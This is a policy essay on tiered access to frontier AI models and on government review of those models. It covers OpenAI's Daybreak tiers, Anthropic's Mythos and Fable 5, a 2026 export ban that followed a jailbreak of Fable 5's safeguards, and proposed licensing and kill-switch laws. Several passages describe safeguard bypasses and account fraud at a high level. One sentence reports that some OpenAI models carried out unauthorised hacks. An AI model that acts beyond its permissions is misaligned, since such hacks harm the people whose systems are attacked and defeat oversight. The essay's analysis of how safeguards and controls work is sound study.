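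Wybitul estimates that even a crude system requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. This is about 17 times the share of traffic that Anthropic's latest classifier refused in testing, although a request for credentials is milder than a refusal. Nearly all of the burden would fall on biologists and doctors.

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) proposes more detailed rules for biology, which it divides into three sets. The narrowest covers knowledge that could contribute to a catastrophe, which models should withhold from both general users and ordinary verified scientists. The second covers dual-use research, such as general methods for engineering viruses, which models could discuss with verified researchers. The third is the large body of harmless biology, including safe questions that sound alarming, which models should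 always answer. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote 542 test questions, with 249 for the first set, 149 for the second and 144 for the third.

BioTIER is a proposal and a test, with no membership scheme. Its most useful feature is that a scientific credential does not give access to everything. Only biosecurity specialists who pass further vetting could access the catastrophic set, to test what information a model can still provide. That would give some protection against a qualified scientist with bad intentions, such as Bruce Ivins seems to have been. Marshall and colleagues also want companies to adopt the same boundaries, since an attacker can otherwise put each question to whichever model will answer it.

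### OpenAI's tiers for cybersecurity

Tiered access is already in use in cybersecurity. OpenAI began a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that restrictions meant to prevent harm had also hindered honest security work. Individuals could take an automated identity check. According to Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, this meant submitting a photo of a government-issued ID, which a company called Persona processed. People who passed met fewer refusals, and a limited set of organisations got more permissive models.

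In April, OpenAI added higher tiers for customers willing to do more to prove they were defenders. Its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a variant that refused less security work and could examine compiled software without its source code. OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams.

The programme is now called Daybreak and has had two tiers since August. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders OpenAI's general-purpose models with fewer restrictions, while Daybreak Red adds models that OpenAI trained specially for security work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes an internal test of how often models complete advanced requests, such as developing a chain of exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them for ordinary users and 2.0% for Blue members. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which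 only Red members can use, completed 95.0%.

Blue membership made so little difference because it removes the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol but not the model's refusal training, which did almost all of the blocking on these requests. OpenAI chose the requests, and they are harder than the work Blue is meant for, so we can learn little from the test about everyday defence, though it does give a good idea of what a criminal would gain from a Red account.

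By November 2026, OpenAI's help page for Daybreak listed the following arrangements, among others:

| Model | Without approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
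| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after separate approval |

Astra reached the "critical" cybersecurity level in OpenAI's risk framework. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in September that not all users had equal access to its cyber capabilities. A Blue member who switches to Astra is treated the same as a non-member. OpenAI says it is working on extending lighter treatment to Blue members on Astra, but its newer 6.2 models have the same restriction. So far, a basic identity check has given users more freedom mainly on models that are no longer the strongest.

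Individuals who apply for Blue must be adults with a paid plan, pass the identity check and sign in with a hardware security key, a small physical device that, unlike a password, a thief can't copy. They can't apply for Red, though a few have it as an exception. Organisations that apply describe their security work and name the workspace they will use. After approval, their staff get access only when an administrator switches Daybreak on for particular people or projects. Members may test only systems that they own or have explicit permission to test, and they may not resell access or build it into a product for customers.

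OpenAI also wants to see what members do. Some business customers have zero data retention, an arrangement under which the provider keeps no copy of their requests. OpenAI warned in April that the permissive models might not be available on those terms, particularly through other companies' platforms, where it knows less about who the user is and why they are asking. Daybreak does not include zero data retention by default. A customer that has it and wants GPT-6 Cyber must first set up what OpenAI calls Private Safety Processing, and must connect from an approved internet address.

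Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* (2026) reports that in September the programme included thousands of defenders across 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces, among them security companies, defence organisations and law enforcement agencies. Partners had also announced more than 35 products and services that use the models. These products and services reach firms that would never apply for access themselves, but they put another company between OpenAI and the person using the model.

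### Anthropic's vetted partners

Anthropic started with a much shorter list of about 40 organisations, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). It announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 to give selected partners early access to a model called Mythos for defensive work (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*). Anthropic had warned that the model, then called Mythos Preview, was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that releasing it widely would be too dangerous.

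With the next version, Anthropic gave vetted partners Mythos 5 and everyone else the more heavily guarded Fable 5. This lets the public use a very capable model for ordinary work even though no one has solved the dual-use dilemma.

The split resembles Wybitul's separate models but is weaker in one important respect, because his public model would not contain the restricted knowledge. Fable 5 has everything that Mythos 5 has, and only the safeguards keep the restricted knowledge from users. Someone with a good enough jailbreak could therefore reach some of what the partners have without passing any check. The advantage for Anthropic is that it avoids training a second model and can restrict a type of request to partners, or open it to the public, by adjusting a classifier.

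This arrangement also makes a partner's account unusually valuable, because a person who gets hold of one does not need a jailbreak for the work that Anthropic has opened to partners.

### When the wrong person gets in

In spring 2026 the press reported that unauthorised people had gained access to Mythos while Anthropic was still offering it only to selected partners. Even a few organisations can have many employees, contractors and computers, most of them outside the provider's control. Suppose each organisation has a 1% chance per year of letting an outsider in, independently of the others. With 40 organisations, the chance of at least one leak in a year is about 33%. With 2,000, the provider should expect about 20 leaks a year. The provider of a programme as large as Daybreak therefore can't rely on keeping every outsider out, and has to detect intruders quickly and limit what each account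 can do.

Fraud is a more familiar problem. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. Those were ordinary accounts, which are far easier to get than a place in Glasswing or Daybreak Red. But the case suggests that a determined organisation will create thousands of accounts, and Blue's individual route may be vulnerable to this because it starts with an automated check.

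A hardware key helps protect against stolen passwords and makes it awkward for strangers to share an account, but it can't stop a verified member from taking money to run other people's requests. OpenAI bans resale but can enforce the ban only if someone notices a violation, which is one reason the company is reluctant to let members hide their activity. As a further safeguard, its newest model, GPT-6 Cyber, checks in with OpenAI more often when a request involves high-risk behaviour, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*.

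Some attackers are who they claim to be. In December 2025, two American cybersecurity professionals pleaded guilty over ransomware attacks on companies. One had managed responses to security incidents, and the other had negotiated with ransomware gangs on behalf of victims. Either could probably have passed a check on his identity, employer and experience. Vetting still gives such people more to lose, because the provider has their names and a record of their requests. That should discourage professionals who want to keep their careers, but it will do less to stop someone who no longer cares about being caught.

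### What banks' experience suggests

Identity checks have a much longer history in finance, where know-your-customer rules are supposed to keep criminals from moving money anonymously. Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested one part of that system in *Global Shell Games* (2012) by studying firms that set up shell companies, which have no real business and can conceal who owns an asset. Under international standards, the firms that create them should identify their customers.

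The researchers posed as consultants who wanted to set up a company and sent more than 7,400 emails to more than 3,700 firms in 182 countries. They randomly varied the emails. Some appeared to come from low-risk customers, while others showed signs of corruption or terrorist financing. Some mentioned the identity rules, and some offered extra money to avoid them.

In 48% of the replies, firms did not ask for proper identification, and in 22% they did not ask for any identity documents. Firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. Reminding firms of the rules had no clear effect, but offering to pay them extra made them much less likely to demand certified documents. This suggests that enforcement matters more than having a rule. Tax havens had been under international pressure for years, which may explain why their firms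 complied more often.

A criminal needs only one careless firm. If each reply has a 48% chance of coming without a proper check, and the firms act independently, someone with five replies has a 96% chance of finding at least one firm that skips the proper check. Attackers seeking AI have fewer options, because only a few companies sell the most capable models, and an attacker who fails with all of them must settle for something weaker. But resellers and cloud platforms add more places to try, and a company that is short of customers has the same reason to be lenient as a firm selling shell companies.

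Estimates of how much money these checks stop are also discouraging. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime suggested in 2011 that authorities seize or freeze about 0.2% of the criminal proceeds that pass through the financial system. Pol (2020), in *Anti-money laundering*, estimated that anti-money-laundering policy as a whole affects less than 0.1% of criminal finances, and that compliance costs more than a hundred times what authorities recover. Both estimates rest on very rough guesses about how much criminal money exists. They also count only what authorities recover, so they miss crimes that people abandoned because laundering the profits looked too difficult.

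A firm that sells shell companies learns little about what happens after the sale, whereas an AI provider can read each request and connect it to a verified person. That also lets the provider limit repeated attempts by someone it has already caught. The banking evidence is therefore a strong argument against relying only on an identity check at sign-up, but a much weaker one against combining identity checks with monitoring. However, AI providers may need a far better success rate than banks, because one missed launderer is a tiny share of the problem, while one user capable of starting a pandemic could account for nearly all of the harm.

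### Legitimate users who are shut out

Identity checks have drawbacks for honest people too, starting with a loss of privacy. A provider that links real names to requests knows which researcher is studying which pathogen, or which security firm has found a vulnerability in which client's network. Wybitul recognises the danger of surveillance and leaks, and recommends clear privacy policies and logging tools that protect users' identities. Some conflict between privacy and enforcement will remain, because the records that help investigators catch a member who resells access are also the ones a hacker or a nosy government would want.

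Delay can matter more than privacy in an emergency. OpenAI reviews each Daybreak application, and its help page gives no deadline for a decision. A security team that has just found an intruder can't wait for approval. Organisations can avoid the delay by applying in advance, but those with the fewest staff are the least likely to do so.

Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August, before Astra, that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across frontier models. According to The Vanguard USA, some researchers told TechCrunch in November that the limits on Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. This complaint applies most strongly to independent researchers, who can't apply for Red however skilled they are.

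It is hard to say how much excluding defenders weakens security, but the benefits of access are easier to see. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* describes how ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, and the EU's own incident response team reviewed 27 software projects using several frontier models, including OpenAI models through Daybreak. Software maintainers assessed 88 of the potential flaws and confirmed 95% of them. Poland's response team used OpenAI models to help find six vulnerabilities in widely used router software, which the manufacturer then fixed. OpenAI picked these examples to promote its programme, so they probably show it at its best. Even so, defenders without access may be missing similar flaws that others could find.

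Money is another barrier. In September, OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidise Daybreak for water systems, electricity grids, local governments, smaller banks, nonprofits and open-source projects. Help Net Security points out that the subsidy is credit for OpenAI's own products, and that the company wants defenders to use it up over six months. The package also includes training and technical support, which may be worth more than the credit to a small water utility that has nobody who can judge whether a reported flaw is real.

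The offer began in the United States, with partner countries to follow. The government bodies OpenAI lists as having access include NATO's communications agency, ENISA, the national cyber agencies of France, Germany and Poland, and Ukraine's digital ministry. That announcement was about Europe and its allies, so it isn't a full list of foreign members. But a hospital in a poor country without close allies has no obvious way to get access. Credential requirements can also exclude people, since requiring a biosafety certificate is sensible only where some authority issues one. Wybitul suggests that providers work with regional authorities and review applicants by hand until something better exists.

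### Who decides who counts as a defender

In April, OpenAI presented its programme as an alternative to hand-picking a few trusted organisations. The company wrote that it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wanted to use clear, objective criteria, such as identity verification, and to automate them over time so that small organisations could qualify as easily as large ones. This contrasted pointedly with Glasswing, which Anthropic had announced a week earlier.

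The objection has merit because nobody at an AI company knows every person who protects a hospital or maintains an obscure but important piece of software. A short list will favour well-known companies, and attackers can then concentrate on everyone else. A published test also gives rejected applicants a basis for contesting the decision.

OpenAI's later practice is harder to reconcile with it. Membership has grown a great deal, and the subsidies reach organisations that Glasswing's first list would never have included. But OpenAI now says that approval is not automatic, even for customers who buy its products. It considers, among other things, an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem, which is a matter of judgement and seems likely to favour large firms. In August the company said that approved individuals could have Red, but by November it was taking applications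 only from organisations. That month, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced the company's most capable security model, which requires a further approval on top of Red. So at the highest tier, OpenAI does decide centrally who may use its best tools for defence.

OpenAI had reason to become stricter, because Astra had crossed the critical threshold and some of the company's own models had carried out unauthorised hacks over the summer. A simple identity check may be enough for a model that gives attackers modest help, but it is far too weak for one that can break into well-defended systems. The April principle assumed that objective signals could distinguish defenders from attackers well enough at every level of capability, which OpenAI evidently no longer believes.

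*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes that independent bodies such as national AI safety institutes, rather than developers, assign AI systems to three tiers, with looser access for learning and stricter access for research and for frontier work. A system would get a tier for each of its capability, autonomy, field of use and safety record, and the highest would apply. Toh and Jain recommend independent bodies because companies can assign tiers quickly but nobody checks them, while laws carry authority but change slowly. Common tiers would stop a company from attracting customers with laxer rules. However, the institute would still have to judge whether each applicant is honest, and wrongly rejecting someone would shut that person out of every company's models at once.

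## What happens when a government decides who may use a model?

Toh and Jain want independent bodies, rather than developers, to decide how widely each AI system is available. In June 2026 the US government started making some of these decisions without an independent body or a law written for the purpose. Over about four weeks, it barred foreigners from two Anthropic models, approved customers for one of them, and had OpenAI offer a new model to a short list of customers before releasing it to the public.

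### A review process that did not exist yet

On 2 June, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies 60 days to prepare a classified test of how capable AI models are at cyberattacks and to design a voluntary framework for reviewing "covered frontier models". The NSA's director would decide which models fall into this category. A developer that took part could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could choose those partners together with officials.

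Under a separate clause, none of these provisions authorises a mandatory licence for developing or releasing AI models. In *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the lobbying firm BGR calls the order a scaled-back version of a draft that Trump rejected on 21 May, hours before he was due to sign it. He reportedly rejected it after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns.

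The 60 days ran until 1 August, but Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. The company had let the government test Fable 5 beforehand, and Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that it received explicit approval to release the model. Officials told Axios that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the order. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) reports that officials had made it clear this release would be the order's first test case. Because the procedure was unfinished, neither side could easily show what the company had agreed to.

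### How a bug report became an export ban

Amazon's researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards within two days of its release. As Herrera and Nolan (2026) recount in *The week that changed AI*, Amazon notified Anthropic, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the finding on 11 June during a call with White House officials about another matter. They referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all frontier models.

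The next day, Amodei had three calls with senior officials, according to Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026). He argued that the bypass was specific and much less dangerous than a universal jailbreak, and asked for more time and information. The officials wanted him to withdraw the model while the company and the government dealt with the problem. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 that afternoon, and both models were offline by 10 p.m.

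Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model or letting any foreign national use it, including foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), identifies two legal grounds. One is a 2018 law that lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule that lets it demand a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of goods or technology reaching the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Commerce can do this by writing privately to a single company, in what officials call an "is-informed" letter.

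### The administration's reasons

Officials believed the bypass was serious. They told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. A White House official told Politico that the government had also consulted the NSA about Amazon's findings and felt it had "proof".

Officials also worried about who might use the models. Lutnick's letter cited the danger of use by military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). A person familiar with the decision said officials suspected that a China-linked group had already gained access to Mythos (Albergotti, *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, 2026).

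Anthropic's list of Mythos partners had already strained its relations with the administration. Herrera and Nolan, drawing on *The Washington Post*, write that the administration approved a list of 111 organisations, then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of having ties to China. A couple of weeks before Fable 5 came out, officials threatened export controls over a foreign organisation's access. A source close to Anthropic says the company quickly cut off a global telecommunications firm when the government asked, without needing a threat.

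Finally, officials objected to how Anthropic responded. Amodei had compared the dangers of his company's technology to those of a nuclear bomb, and officials were baffled that he wouldn't take a model down over a known weakness. Sacks, who still advises Trump, said Amodei had refused to fix it. One senior official called export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". People close to Anthropic deny this, and say the government set a 90-minute deadline to remove the models and gave no details of the threat.

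These reasons explain the directive better together than separately. A flaw in Fable 5's safeguards is a poor reason to restrict Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners. Concern about the partner list would explain why the directive covered both. But an Anthropic spokesperson told Albergotti that the White House hadn't mentioned Chinese access when it discussed the jailbreak and the controls with the company. If Chinese access was a main reason, Anthropic had no chance to respond to it.

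### What Anthropic and outside experts disputed

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objects that the government's letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. Anthropic understood the bypass to consist largely of asking the model to read some software and fix any flaws, and the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. The company also argued that no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so recalling a model over one narrow bypass would set a standard that no new model could meet.

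Anthropic did not object to the government having the power to block releases, but it wanted that power to be based in law and the process to be "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

Many security professionals took Anthropic's side. *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models* (Poireault, 2026) describes an open letter from 54 of them, and Reuters later counted more than 80 signatories. They pointed out that any good coding assistant must be able to spot insecure code, and that rival models, including Chinese ones, could do this too. They thought it dangerous to take the best tools away from defenders without good reason. William Wright, who runs a security company and did not sign, thought the government's worries about jailbreaks were probably real but that cutting off access so abruptly would cause chaos.

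Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who signed the letter, went further, saying that almost nobody in the industry believed the action had any factual basis, as AsiaOne reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). But the signatories had not seen the NSA's assessment, and many work for companies that benefit from powerful models. Their argument about rival models is stronger because Anthropic later named the models that had found the same flaws, so that others could check. The administration gave no comparable account of its evidence. Based on the public evidence, Anthropic had the better technical case, though the NSA may have known something that would change this.

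In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads export controls at the Commerce Department, defended the decision before a House committee. S&P Global (2026) reports that he denied acting on a phone call and said the directive rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. Asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing group elsewhere in the department. Other departments normally review export licence applications, but he said letters like this one did not need their agreement. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own specialists rated the original safeguards more highly than the directive suggests.

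### Why everyone lost access

The directive covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. It therefore had to either risk criminal penalties or turn the models off for everyone, including American users.

Checking passports at sign-up would not have been enough to comply. As the law firm Greenberg Traurig explains in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), many requests reach a model through other companies' software. An American business might build Fable 5 into a programming tool that its staff in Poland use, or run an automated agent that passes on text from customers anywhere. Anthropic sees the business's account, but the law applies to the employee or customer behind the request. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* concludes that the compliance mechanism the directive required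 did not exist.

Even if the rule had been workable, it would have been poorly suited to preventing most misuse. A check is useful only if it stops malicious users more often than legitimate ones, and nationality is a poor predictor of whether someone is a criminal. Nationality is more relevant to stopping foreign intelligence services, but they are also the attackers best able to borrow or buy an American identity.

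The letter also had legal problems. Mayer Brown notes that Commerce had long held that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred, and had published three opinions saying so. Congress was considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have this power. Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher at the institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter.

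### How the models came back

Mythos 5 returned first. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and their foreign employees from the licence requirement, along with Anthropic's own foreign staff. Fable 5 stayed offline, although it had stronger safeguards. This order makes sense as a decision about access, but not as one about safeguards. The government could examine a short list of known customers that run critical infrastructure, so the access rule was fairly easy to apply to them. It could not examine Fable 5's users in the same way, and it had been impossible to apply the rule selectively to the public.

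Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day. By then Anthropic had trained its new classifier to block Amazon's technique. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Lutnick wrote that the company had also agreed to look for and address security risks, to cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. He kept the option of restoring the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

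Anthropic published a more detailed list of commitments. It promised to give the government early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with company engineers available during testing. It will tell officials about significant jailbreaks and let them test the fixes. It also promised staff and computing power for joint research.

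It is hard to tell how much the classifier contributed. It dealt with the one weakness the government had described to Anthropic, and gave officials a reason to change their decision. But it did nothing about the partner list or suspected Chinese access. The promises to cooperate and report were more relevant to those concerns. In his public announcement, quoted by Fox Business in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026), Lutnick refers to an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. He does not explain there what level of risk would have been acceptable on 12 June, so another company could not use the announcement to work out how strong its safeguards must be.

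The government also continued to influence access after Lutnick withdrew the controls. Anthropic was still coordinating with officials about which Glasswing partners could have Mythos 5, and Quartz (2026) reported on 9 July that only a narrow set of American organisations had it.

### OpenAI's approved customers

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that the government had asked it to start with a small group of trusted partners, whose names the company had shared with officials. The government approved each of the roughly 20 partners individually, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026). OpenAI assessed Sol as below the "critical" cyber level that Astra later reached.

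While the partners used Sol, CAISI evaluated it and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. The administration approved a public release 13 days later. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the process a "collaborative back and forth" in which reviewers raised concerns and the company resolved them. This was much less disruptive than Anthropic's experience, largely because it came before the public release, when nobody had built a product on Sol yet.

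OpenAI still objected to making the arrangement a long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from ordinary users and from defenders who are not on the list. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman who has worked on AI legislation, complained that officials were choosing customers company by company with "No law. No process. No oversight." OpenAI did not name the partners, so outsiders could not judge whether the choices were sensible.

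It is also doubtful that the process was fully voluntary. OpenAI received the request while its main rival's products were offline on government orders. At the July hearing, a congressman asked Kessler how he could make the next company come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had tools to limit the spread of their models if they did not follow the path in the executive order. A system that depends on this threat has much of the force of a licensing law but lacks the published criteria and rights of appeal that a law could provide.

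### Licensing as a design

A proper licensing system has to settle several matters that officials improvised in June:

- **Who needs permission.** The rule can cover every developer, or only those above some level of computing power, spending or measured capability. Lutnick's letter covered one company.
- **What the permission is for.** A licence can apply to training a model, releasing it, or serving particular users. A training licence allows the earliest intervention, but at that point nobody knows what the model will be able to do.
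- **What evidence counts.** Tests could come from the developer, from independent evaluators or from the government. The system also needs a standard that the results must meet.
- **How to appeal.** An applicant needs reasons for a refusal, and someone other than the official who refused to review them.

A government's decision depends partly on who bears the burden of proof. If a company needs a licence, it has to show that its model is safe enough. If it may release the model unless the government intervenes, officials have to show that the model is dangerous. Doubt therefore counts against release under the first rule and in favour of it under the second. Misuse safeguards leave a lot of doubt, since no amount of testing can prove that a universal jailbreak doesn't exist. Two regulators could reach opposite decisions from the same test results because their laws place the burden differently.

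*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues, made an influential case for considering licences. It argues that the most capable models have three features that make ordinary regulation too slow. Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, sometimes after release. Misuse is difficult to stop once a model is widely available. Capabilities also spread quickly, as others copy, steal or reproduce the model. The paper proposes safety standards, a duty to register and report to the government, and ways to enforce these rules, with licensing among the strongest. Governments already require licences in fields such as aviation and drug manufacturing.

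They thought licensing the systems of 2023 might be excessive but could become justified if models posed severe enough risks to public safety. Mythos 5, with the hacking skills Anthropic attributes to it, is much closer to that condition than anything available in 2023. The Fable 5 episode also fits their point about safeguards, since people outside the company found a way around the safeguards within days. It fits their point about spread less well, because Anthropic had kept the weights and so could withdraw both models in under five hours.

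### Objections to licensing

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator ends up serving the companies it is supposed to control. Strict licensing could protect the AI companies that already dominate, because they can afford lawyers and months of testing, while a small competitor may not be able to. In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of supporting regulation as a capture strategy "based on fear-mongering".

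Political favour is a related danger. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over military use of its models. Officials say this did not influence the export controls. In July, Altman confirmed that OpenAI was discussing a possible government stake in the company with the administration that had just reviewed its model. There is no public evidence that either relationship changed a decision, but officials who decide privately and company by company have no good way to show that it didn't. Published criteria and an independent regulator would help, as would a rule against the government owning shares in a company whose products it licenses.

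Delay is another drawback. If a company replaces its best model every four months, a 30-day review takes up a quarter of the time before the next one arrives. Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that anything that slows development will leave the United States behind, and that criminals don't care about export rules. The executive order would let trusted defenders use a model before the public does, but only after the government has had its own period of access. The public would wait longer, but defenders would have time to repair their systems before attackers have the same tool, which may be worth some delay.

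Licensing also depends on the expertise of the people who assess applications. The bureau that issued the directive relied on CAISI for technical judgement, and the executive order gives the decision about covered models to the NSA. Both bodies have relevant expertise, but reviewing every major release would take much more work than examining one or two models in a crisis. A regulator without enough experts might approve whatever the company's own tests supported, or refuse anything that looked alarming.

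Then there is the choice of threshold. Computing power is popular because a developer can estimate it before training begins, but its meaning changes as methods improve. Suppose that a dangerous capability currently takes *C*₀ operations of training and that this requirement falls by a factor of *k* each year. After *t* years it takes:

$$C(t) = \frac{C_0}{k^t}$$

If *C*₀ is 10²⁶ and *k* is 3, the requirement drops below 10²⁵ after about two years and one month. A law with a threshold of 10²⁵ would then start to miss new models that have the capability. Over the same period, growing budgets would push many harmless models above the threshold, and the regulator would spend more of its time on them.

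The executive order avoids this problem by testing capability directly. Capability is a better measure of danger, but testing it requires a working model, so the test comes too late for a decision about training. The test is also classified, so a developer may not know in advance whether its model will qualify.

### The bills in Congress

After June, several politicians and one AI company proposed giving the government clearer legal authority to stop a model. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the main bills, and Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) covers a draft that Anthropic has shared privately with members of Congress.

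| Proposal | What would trigger a block | Who could impose it |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | A finding of "imminent catastrophic risk" from developing, releasing or internally using a model | The Commerce Secretary, by emergency order |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escaped model | A federal judge in Washington, at Commerce's request |
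| AI Kill Switch Act | Certain catastrophic incidents that an AI system has caused | The Homeland Security Secretary |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A model that meets the bill's definition of superintelligence | Congress, through the ban itself |

Under most of these measures, a company could release a model without asking permission, and the government would have to find a reason to stop it. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, comes closest to requiring permission, because it would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists to protect the public.

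The FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Secretary much of the power that Lutnick used in June, with a firmer legal basis and a stricter standard for using it. The Secretary would have to find an imminent catastrophe, and a model that helps find minor software flaws would be hard to describe as one. But the same official would make that finding and act on it. The bill's requirements for independent audits and incident reports would at least give the Secretary better evidence than a phone call from a competitor or an investor.

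Anthropic's draft would have made the June directive very difficult to issue. Commerce would have had to persuade a judge that the bypass created a near-term risk of enormous damage, and Anthropic would have presented its evidence about rival models. Under the draft, no other federal agency could suspend a model. The company has an obvious interest in these limits, though they also resemble the lawful process it asked for on 12 June. A possible weakness is that the government might have good evidence of a dangerous jailbreak but be unable to show that $1 billion of damage is foreseeable. The draft partly addresses this by requiring registered outside evaluators to review each company regularly and to report an imminent risk of the listed kinds to Commerce within 72 hours.

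Anthropic's published framework, on which the draft builds, applies only to developers of very large models that have more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion, according to Baker Botts. This spares small companies the cost of compliance, which reduces the risk of regulatory capture, but it also exempts a small company that finds a cheap way to build something dangerous.

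The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representative Ted Lieu plans to push for, would require developers to keep the technical ability to shut down their systems. Anthropic had this ability in June, so the requirement seems achievable for a model that runs on a company's own servers. But the government could order a shutdown only after a catastrophic incident, so the order could stop an ongoing attack or prevent a second one but could not prevent the first.

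Senator Mark Warner's proposed SAFE AI Act would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology lead the testing and verification of models. It would also prohibit software designed to bypass AI safety controls. The ban would use the law to protect technical safeguards and might deter companies from selling jailbreaking tools, but it would need an exception for researchers who look for weaknesses to report.

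None of these proposals had become law by the start of December 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate that November. These majorities make it easier for a bill to reach the president, but overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 House votes and 67 Senate votes if every member votes, so Democrats would need dozens of Republicans to join them. Unfinished bills also expire when the new Congress begins in January, so their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

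The FRONTIER Act had the broadest support before the election, with 11 co-sponsors from both parties. Trahan is now rewriting it and may go ahead without Jay Obernolte, the Republican who introduced it. Lau and colleagues report that her version would expand incident reporting and override only less strict state AI laws. A stronger bill may please the new majority, but losing Obernolte would make it harder to find the Republican votes needed to override a veto.

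### The European Union's powers

The EU's AI Act already applies to every major developer. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, though a provider can argue that its model is an exception. Providers of such models don't need permission to release them, but they must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents.

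Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model and order the provider to reduce a risk. If necessary, it can restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies can challenge these fines in the EU's courts.

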